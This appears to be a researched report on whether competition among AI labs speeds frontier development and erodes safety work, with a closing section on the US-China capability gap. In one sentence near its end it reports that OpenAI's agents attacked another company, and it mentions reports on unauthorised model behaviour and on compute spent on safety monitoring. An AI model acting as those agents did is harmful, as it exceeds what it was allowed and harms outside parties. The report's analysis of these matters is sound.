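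Competition can even increase spending on safety when failures are expensive. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use the model for a chatbot and lose money if the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that prevents such mistakes has lower costs and wins business from its rivals. Because part of each agency's gain comes from its rivals, each spends more on safety than would maximize their combined profits.

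However, the model's supplier may spend too little on safety. In the main version of Tsoy's analysis, the supplier doesn't pay directly for accidents, and its customers keep part of the benefit when it makes the model safer. A legal minimum standard raises spending, but a very strict one could make the supplier leave the market. The analysis covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

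Penalties also work least well for those risks. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond a certain point a bigger disaster doesn't mean a bigger penalty, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to impose one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. Harm often falls on people who never bought the product, such as victims of fake intimate images, and they can't punish the developer by switching to a competitor.

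### Fear of disaster

It might seem that a race would be safe if every developer feared a disaster equally, whoever caused it. Armstrong and colleagues already assume this, since a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Their teams take risks because they also dislike losing. What matters is how bad losing is *compared with* a disaster:

e = (own success − rival's safe success)/(own success − disaster)

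A developer that values its own success at 100, a rival's safe success at 40 and a failed project at 0 has an enmity of 60/100, or 0.6. If it instead values failure at −1,100 because it thinks failure could kill everyone, its enmity falls to 60/1,200, or 0.05. With μ = 1, up to 20 such teams could race and all choose complete safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives other reasons why enmity may be well below 1. Being first might not be a large advantage, and a disaster could damage the wider economy that every company depends on. A windfall clause, under which a company promises to share any extraordinary profits, could lower enmity further because everyone else would lose less if a rival succeeded.

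So developers who believe the most alarming warnings should be the least willing to cut corners. One exception is a developer that thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, which is how some people in the American industry talk about China. Another is a developer that thinks its rival is careless. A team with no enmity, competing at μ = 1 against one rival whose safety is fixed at 0.5, would lose seven times out of eight if it chose complete safety. It does best on average by lowering its safety to 0.83, which improves its chance of beating the careless rival.

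Anthropic's belief that responsible companies should be at the frontier follows a similar logic and raises a similar worry. A developer that sincerely wants to prevent a disaster can end up taking risks it would never take if it had no competitors. This can happen if just one competitor doesn't believe in the danger, or if the developer wrongly thinks one doesn't.

### When rivals can respond

All of this assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. Real developers compete for years and see at least some of what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time, where a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader may benefit from pausing until safety catches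 up, even if no government requires it. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Secrecy is a problem here because a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their 2013 model, where knowing a rival was close made a team less careful. But teams in that model can't reward restraint or respond to a breach of it. OpenAI and Anthropic can do both, so the case for openness is probably stronger for them than it is in the model.

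But several of the newest models don't predict how much rivals would spend on safety, because they fix either safety spending or the rate of safety progress in advance. Fudenberg and Koh's model and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both assume that safety improves at a rate the companies can't change. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets safety research at 5% of each company's compute. A rule raising that share to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the companies chose their pace of research jointly. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so none of these figures is a forecast. Within this model, though, slowing the race reduces the risk far more than increasing the safety budget does.

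## Does competition bring the next model sooner?

If slowing the race reduces the risk so much, it matters how much competition speeds up development. Competition almost certainly brings some finished models to customers sooner, but it is less clear that it leads developers to *train* a much stronger model sooner. Rivalry attracts money and gives developers a reason to hurry, but it also splits the available chips among them and leads them to keep discoveries secret.

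### Earlier release without earlier training

If a single developer improves its models steadily and releases one a year, its customers are on average using a model six months behind its best. If four equally good developers each release one model a year, spaced three months apart, customers who always switch to the newest model are on average only six weeks behind, even though no developer has trained a model faster. This gain happens only once, because when developers already release each model as soon as they finish it, competition can bring the next release forward only if training also finishes sooner.

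Fudenberg and Koh include this gap in their model, where there is a delay before a company's internal progress earns money or becomes visible to its rival.

Google's response to ChatGPT probably involved both kinds of speed-up. Google had presented a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but hadn't made it a general product. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, which was an earlier release of something it already had. In April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined group released a new model, Gemini, in December. ChatGPT may well have led Google to train Gemini sooner, but outsiders don't know when Google would otherwise have trained it.

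American reactions to DeepSeek are harder to interpret. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best released model on several tests. About a week later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already said in December that the model would come out around the end of January, so the date isn't evidence of a quick reaction to R1. Altman's remark is good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's release plans, but not that it affected training.

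Journalists often describe one launch as a reply to another, but the dates don't always support this. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* says OpenAI halved the price of a mid-tier model in response to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By the article's dates, OpenAI released the cheaper model on 26 October 2026, two days before Google announced Carbon.

Launches also tend to cluster. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in one week of early September, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. The companies could be reacting to rivals, but some launches would coincide by chance. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from the same four companies between January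 and 18 November, almost one a week.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from then until June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

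"Changed hands" overstates the rivalry because about half of these changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. Three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended that way: o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5.

Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of lead, even one smaller than the measurement error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch's table for analyzing leads shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

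Short leads don't necessarily mean faster progress, either. The frontier rises 14 to 16 ECI points a year, or about two points every seven weeks. A company that splits a six-point improvement into three releases creates more changes of lead without improving any faster. The Decoder notes that the jumps have become smaller and more frequent.

### What the economics of patent races predicts

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s: do more firms competing for an invention bring it sooner? Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagines n identical firms competing for a prize that goes to whichever succeeds first. A firm that spends x succeeds at a rate h(x). If h is 0.5 a year, for example, the firm has about a 4% chance of success each month and an expected wait of two years. The firms' luck is independent, so the expected wait for the first success by anyone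 is:

1/(n × h(x))

With at least two firms in the race, each new rival makes every firm spend less, because each is less likely to win. The firms' combined rate of success still rises, so the invention arrives sooner.

In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), they instead pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. A new rival then makes each firm spend *more* per year, because the race will probably end sooner. A high rate of spending won't last as long, and a slow firm is more likely to lose the prize.

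The table shows an invented example. Each firm's yearly success rate is the square root of its spending, with spending measured as a fraction of the prize. Firms discount future money at 10% a year.

| When firms pay | Each of two firms spends | Each of four firms spends | Expected wait with two | Expected wait with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (Loury) | 12% of the prize | 9% of the prize | 17 months | 10 months |
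| Until someone wins (Lee and Wilde) | 13% of the prize a year | 19% of the prize a year | 17 months | 7 months |

AI developers order chips and data centres well in advance, but pay for staff and electricity as they go. More firms don't always mean more research, though, because a single large company can run several projects side by side. Sah and Stiglitz argue in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that the amount of research can stay the same when the number of firms changes.

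A race can also cost a great deal and save very little time. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that a firm in a winner-take-all race cares about the whole prize, but society gains only the time between the firm's success and the date a rival would have succeeded. A developer that beats its rival by a month wins the whole prize, even though the world gets the invention only a month earlier.

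These theories fit frontier AI only loosely. They assume a single prize that ends the race, whereas AI developers overtake one another and keep competing. They also assume that each firm can buy as much research as it is willing to pay for, which isn't possible when chips are scarce.

### Splitting the compute

To see what scarcity does, take another invented example. A fixed stock of compute X is split equally among n developers, and each succeeds at a rate of a(X/n)^γ. Here a is a constant, and γ (gamma) measures how much a developer gains from having more compute in one place. Adding up all n developers gives a total rate of:

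n × a(X/n)^γ = aX^γ n^(1−γ)

If γ is 0.5, splitting one developer's compute among four doubles the total rate (4^0.5 = 2), so the expected wait halves. If γ is 1.5, the split halves the total rate (4^−0.5 = 0.5), so the expected wait doubles. If γ is 1, the split makes no difference.

A low γ suits research with many promising ideas that developers can test with little compute. A high γ suits a model that needs one very large training run, because four clusters a quarter of the size can't do the same job. Such a run may even be impossible below some minimum amount of compute. Suppose it needs as much as the whole industry has today. One developer with all of it could start now, but four equal developers would have to wait until each one's share had quadrupled, which takes a year if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes.

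The benefit of parallel attempts also depends on the developers trying different methods. If all four use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, the extra attempts add nothing. With γ at 0.5, each developer then works at half the rate of a single developer with all the compute, so the wait doubles instead of halving.

But the stock of compute isn't fixed, because rivalry attracts investment. Even with γ at 1.5, four developers could match a single developer if they had 59% more compute in total (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59). Nobody knows how much of the 77% rise in capital spending planned for 2026 is due to competition, or how much reflects higher prices.

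In most recent models of the AI race, development is faster when there are more developers. Gan models the time it takes laboratories to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three laboratories would take 18 months, a figure borrowed from a scenario. In the model, two would take 27.7 months and four would take 14.6, because each laboratory puts more of its compute into capability research when it has more rivals. The share is 11% with two laboratories, 50% with three and 95% with four.

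This result depends on each new laboratory adding its own compute. If four laboratories each had only a quarter as much compute, Gan's formula would give 22.4 months, even if they put 95% of it into research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and still finds that more firms increase total speed, because firms move resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win.

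A developer without rivals might have all the chips it needed and be the best able to train a much more capable model soon, but if it feared a disaster, it could also be the least inclined to do so. When the laboratories in Gan's model follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions about the danger, and a developer that saw little danger would have much less reason to wait.

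### Money, chips and ideas

Extra capital speeds up training only if it buys more of what training needs. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes frontier developers as competing for the same capital, compute, talent and data. If chipmakers can't increase their output this year and every developer doubles its budget, the developers mostly drive up prices. In later years, those higher prices pay for new factories. Bidding for chips could therefore bring later models sooner but do little to speed up the next one, and could even delay it at a developer that gets outbid.

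Competition also reduces what developers earn from each customer. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1, and that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. DeepSeek and MiniMax cut prices in response to new American open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

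If serving a customer costs half the old price, a 20% price cut removes 40% of the profit, and the developer has to sell 67% more to make the same profit as before. Lower prices may bring in that many customers, but serving them takes chips that could have been used to train the next model. For now, investors cover much of the cost of training, so thin profits probably don't slow it much, though they would matter far more if investors became less willing to pay.

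Secrecy leads developers to repeat one another's work. If four developers each run 100 experiments, and 50 of those are the same at all four, they test 250 ideas between them instead of 400. But ideas still spread as staff change jobs and rivals study each other's products. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Copying lets more developers try to build a model better than the current best, though copying alone won't produce one. It also makes a discovery less valuable to the company that paid for it.

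Secrecy may not matter much at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances there mainly to more training compute, with only modest contributions from shared or company-specific methods. If that is right, splitting compute among competitors delays progress far more than keeping ideas secret. But the analysis is from February, and METR later found that faster growth in training compute wasn't what sped up Anthropic's progress, so methods may have become more important during the year.

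Gan concludes that complete openness would slow development. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This works only if laboratories fear the danger and publish everything without delay. In practice they release findings late and keep some private, which gives them a reason to race again.

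### No industry without competition to compare

The ECI frontier has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, and the change came soon after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. We would expect this if competition speeds up development. But developers also began using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models that year, and they were spending more on compute.

Economists have the same difficulty with other industries. Levin and Reiss explain that demand, technical opportunity and a firm's ability to profit from its inventions affect both an industry's structure and its research spending. A promising technology can attract many companies and improve quickly even if the companies don't affect one another's pace.

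A better test would be a period when some developers slowed down for reasons unrelated to their rivals. August 2026 came close. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers have to slow down and can't overtake. But the slowdown lasted only weeks, and a model released in that time would usually have begun training much earlier, so it was too short to show whether rivals would change their training plans.

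If competition caused the whole increase in pace from about 8 to 14 ECI points a year, then without it a gain of 17 points over GPT-6 Astra would come roughly 11 months later, in October 2028 instead of late November 2027. Competition's share is probably smaller, since a single developer would also have had good reason to use reinforcement learning. But developers were already competing before 2024, so the older pace may include some of the effect. Developers' internal records of when they scheduled training runs, and why they moved them, would be much better evidence than release dates.

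## Has competition reduced safety work in practice?

Developers reveal even less about their safety work than about their training schedules. In a draft share prospectus in September 2026, Anthropic called this work "resource-intensive" but didn't disclose the cost (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Outsiders have to rely on a few figures on compute and staff, leaks about testing, published evaluations, delayed releases, and changes to the companies' written promises.

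### How much compute goes to safety

The best public figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in one sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The 6% is close to the 5% that Gan assumed when modelling the race. Anthropic considers its figures conservative because it classed as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally. If such work took another 10% of the total, for example, counting half of it as safety work would raise the share from 6% to 11%.

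It isn't entirely clear what the figures cover. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes them as compute for safety *monitoring*, which is only one kind of safety work. If monitoring adds about 20% to the compute that agents use, as it does at OpenAI, a company whose agents used 30% of its research compute would need another 6% for monitoring, so it could report a figure like Anthropic's without doing any safety research.

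Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that measuring compute also misses research that depends mostly on people's expertise. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures, but there is no standard method for calculating them. One week of data can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, left for Anthropic and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is good evidence that OpenAI put commercial work ahead of safety. It is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, since a company with no rivals would also want products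 to sell.

### Shorter tests

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest reported case of a developer rushing its tests because of a rival. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to announce it before Google's event, and that safety staff had only nine days for their tests. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

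In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to evaluate its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources said the tests had become less thorough as the company tried to keep its competitive edge.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This could explain part of the change, since an automated system can run the same number of tests in fewer days. But automation helps mainly with tests that somebody has already designed. Testers with only a week would probably have missed some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, which one tester told the Financial Times were discovered only two months into the work.

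Companies have also released models before publishing their safety results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first report on the model's safety several weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without such a report and published one in August. When a report comes late, customers start using the model before outsiders can look for gaps in the tests, though the company may still have done the tests on time.

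To link any of this to competition, researchers would need to know how many days each model spent in testing and which dates the company changed, but no developer publishes such a record. Consistently shorter tests just before a rival's launch would be much stronger evidence than a general trend towards shorter tests.

### Weaker promises

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. One company's safeguards do less good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every company had this clause, a single careless release could lower standards across the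 industry.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and strengthened the safeguards, even though Anthropic was already offering Mythos. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause for this model.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (first published in September 2023) dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its models became more dangerous than it could handle. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* explains that Anthropic replaced the commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out public goals that the company grades itself against. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

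Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave rivalry as the reason for the change. He told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argued that the world wouldn't be safer if one company paused while the others pushed on. Tech Trenches accepts this logic but notes that Anthropic's valuation had grown from about $4 billion to $380 billion between the two versions, which made a pause far more expensive. It doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change.

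The old promise also had an exception. A version from October 2024 already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In the same month that Anthropic dropped the pledge, it began withholding Mythos from the public, giving up some of its lead. So the company still delayed a release after it stopped promising to, but outsiders lost a fixed standard that they could hold it to.

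In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that the institute fears this will press other firms to lower their standards too. The similar changes are consistent with competitive pressure, but the four companies may have had other reasons in common.

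Regulation is one such reason. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a good reason to remove any rule it isn't sure it can keep, even if it has no rivals. Kaplan's explanation makes competition the more likely cause in Anthropic's case, but we have no equally direct statement from the other three.

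### What Anthropic told investors

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors in its public prospectus that the call doesn't describe the company's plans for developing or releasing models.

Anthropic had already explained the apparent contradiction when it launched Opus 5.5. It said the call was about models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Anthropic expected developers to be able to train such models soon and didn't think today's safeguards would be enough for them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes from the filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would take the other pacing steps only if the whole industry did.

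In practice, Anthropic has gone a little further than that by delaying pretraining of its next model without waiting for rivals to do the same.

The prospectus is more useful as a guide to the pressures on the company. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If Anthropic released no new models for six months, almost all of its revenue would have to come from older models that normally bring in less than a fifth of it. Dagens PS reports that two customers supplied almost a quarter of revenue in 2025, and that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors.

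Anthropic also told investors that it had to divide limited funds between compute, talent and safety. But it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, so money is unlikely to limit its safety research. Chips, experienced staff and time are much scarcer. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned it might develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

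None of this proves that Anthropic has skipped a test. Lawyers fill the risk section of a prospectus with things that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits if they do. The revenue figure is better evidence because it describes what has already happened, and it shows that delaying a release would be expensive, though Anthropic has sometimes accepted that cost.

### More staff and outside evaluators

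Other evidence suggests that safety work has increased. At OpenAI, documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026. OpenAI says no other major research area grew by as many workweeks. Some of the people who joined this work were new hires, and others moved from other research.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI's priorities changed, because the company gave only the percentage increase in safety work. If safety took 10% of research workweeks in January and then grew by 77% while all other research grew by 50%, its share would rise only to 11.6%. If other research didn't grow at all, the share would reach 16.4%. OpenAI's agents have also taken over some coding and other routine research work, which could have freed people for safety without slowing other work.

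Growth sped up significantly after the Hugging Face breach in July, which suggests that OpenAI was responding more to its own failure than to a rival. However, the growth had begun before the breach.

Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly 3% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Some of them will make models and their weights safer, but the move is partly an investment in a better product, because customers want a service that stays online and protects their data.

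The best example of rivals copying a safety measure is the pledge to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to that of the company's risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of AI research done by AI.

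Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). This is what Amodei means by a "race to the top". OpenAI might have found it awkward to refuse a safeguard its closest rival had just accepted, especially while the public was worried about both companies.

But the pledge doesn't require either company to slow down, and its value depends on what evaluators can see and publish. For example, the public never saw most of the best evidence from METR's work inside Anthropic. Evaluators can still warn the company's leaders or report a serious incident, but the public would find it hard to tell a thorough inspection from a weak one.

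Transparency seems to spread between companies too. On 16 September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released the first six (Soni). Anthropic published its compute figures the next day. In November, OpenAI released its log-perplexity record, and Microsoft followed with a figure of its own. These dates are too close together to assume that each company copied the last, and Anthropic must have started gathering its data well before OpenAI's announcement. But Microsoft openly presented its disclosure as support for OpenAI's.

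### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known ranking of AI companies on safety. The latest edition of its AI Safety Index, from July 2026, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral got Fs. The other two companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, were also in the bottom half.

Seven researchers and governance experts set the grades, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists the six areas they judged: how companies assess risks, the harm their products already cause, their written safety rules, their plans for existential threats, their governance, and how much they disclose. No company got an A in any area, and the panel called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

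Some companies' grades have fallen. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI had a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek each had a D. Anthropic's overall grade didn't change. A grade could fall because the company did less, because others raised expectations, or because a different panel graded more strictly.

Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit a company that makes open models. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers, but that also makes testing before release more important. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, four of the five lowest-ranked companies, didn't respond to the survey, so some of them may do safety work that the panel never saw. Not responding is some evidence of how open a company is, but much weaker evidence of how safe its models are.

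A single grade also combines very different concerns. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but that the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Someone worried mainly about loss of control might weigh that criticism differently from someone worried about war. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral.

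Chinese companies are especially hard to compare. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, which covers an earlier edition, reports the institute's own caution that China's stricter national rules may explain why Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek scored low on self-governance and transparency. A company that has to satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public has less need to publish its own policy. However, Chinese chatbot rules have focused on content and social harms, and a model can pass those checks and still be dangerous in other ways.

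Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a more detailed framework. It has "yellow lines", which give early warning of dangers such as help with biological weapons, and "red lines" for risks that developers shouldn't accept. But the 2024 commitments don't include specific thresholds, and the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

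The index gives only limited support to the idea that competition reduces safety work. Three of the four companies with the best grades face intense competition and are also the most likely to build a much more capable model first. Companies further behind generally get lower grades, as we would expect if they take more risks, but they may also have less money for safety teams or fewer dangerous capabilities to test. Grades range from C+ to F within the same industry, which suggests that leadership, resources and national rules also matter a lot.

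### What competition explains

Competition probably caused Anthropic to drop its pause pledge and probably shortened the tests of GPT-4o. It's reasonable to think competition also shortened OpenAI's tests in 2025, but the evidence depends on anonymous sources, and automation explains some of the change. OpenAI's clause about other developers' releases is direct evidence that rivals can affect its safety rules, but OpenAI hasn't publicly used the clause to weaken a safeguard.

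The increases in safety work have more mixed causes. The Hugging Face breach best explains the faster growth in OpenAI's safety staff. Customers give Anthropic a reason to spend on reliability and privacy. Rivalry partly explains the matched pledge on evaluators, but Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning only days before Amodei's essay, and both companies wanted to reassure the public and investors. Because so much happened in two weeks, we can't separate the effects of these pressures.

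The evidence doesn't show that competition has reduced the total amount of safety work. At OpenAI, at least, the total has clearly grown, but that growth doesn't show that safety work has kept up with the danger. OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, human safety effort per unit of agent work would have fallen by 84% (1 − 1.77/11), even if all of the 77% rise in safety workweeks had come during those months. Automated monitoring makes up for some of this. But in September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

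Competition has most visibly weakened safety measures that take time, such as long tests and promises to pause. Companies have been more willing to match one another on measures that don't delay releases, such as admitting evaluators and publishing incident reports. OpenAI's training pause in August was an exception. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* noted that OpenAI slowed down while Meta pressed ahead. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company.

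## How close are American and Chinese developers, and what is each after?

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually point to China rather than to competition between American companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, so his estimate was reasonable. Whether every month counts depends on what China is trying to do.

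### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model's ECI score on each day and counting how long ago the best American model last scored about the same or lower. From 2023 to late 2025, the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Other measurements use different tests or compare different models. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract puzzles. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking.

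| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, April 2026 | The same | 2 months |
| UK AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier | 4 to 7 months |
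| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is usually similar to China's lag behind the United States, because nearly all of the leading Chinese models have been open-weight while the leading American developers keep theirs closed. The two lags can differ, though, because American companies also release open-weight models and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. If Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even if China were catching up.

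The public figures also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about four months. If an American developer always waited that long and its Chinese rival released everything immediately, a public lag of seven months would mean a real lag of 11 months. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, which widens the gap, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Chinese companies may be holding models back as well.

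The gap can look different in points than in months. The four-month lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models corresponded to 8 ECI points, which the frontier would take about seven months to gain at its usual 14 points a year. The two measures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If an American company releases a model that is 8 points better just after a Chinese developer has matched the best American model, the Chinese developer is 8 points behind but hardly any time behind, since the model it matched was the leader until that release.

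### Why some figures show near-parity

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement over how close DeepSeek V4 Pro is to American models. It scored 97% on one mathematics test, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, and 90% on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for the US government, which is one side in this rivalry, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which scores to publish.

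A test that is too easy makes any two strong models look alike. If two models are 8 ECI points apart and a benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, Epoch's formula predicts scores of 70% and 30% when the benchmark's difficulty is midway between the models. It predicts 99.4% and 96.6% when the benchmark is 20 points easier. Developers can also tune their models to public tests more easily than to private ones.

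Percentage estimates of the gap are even more confusing. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October.

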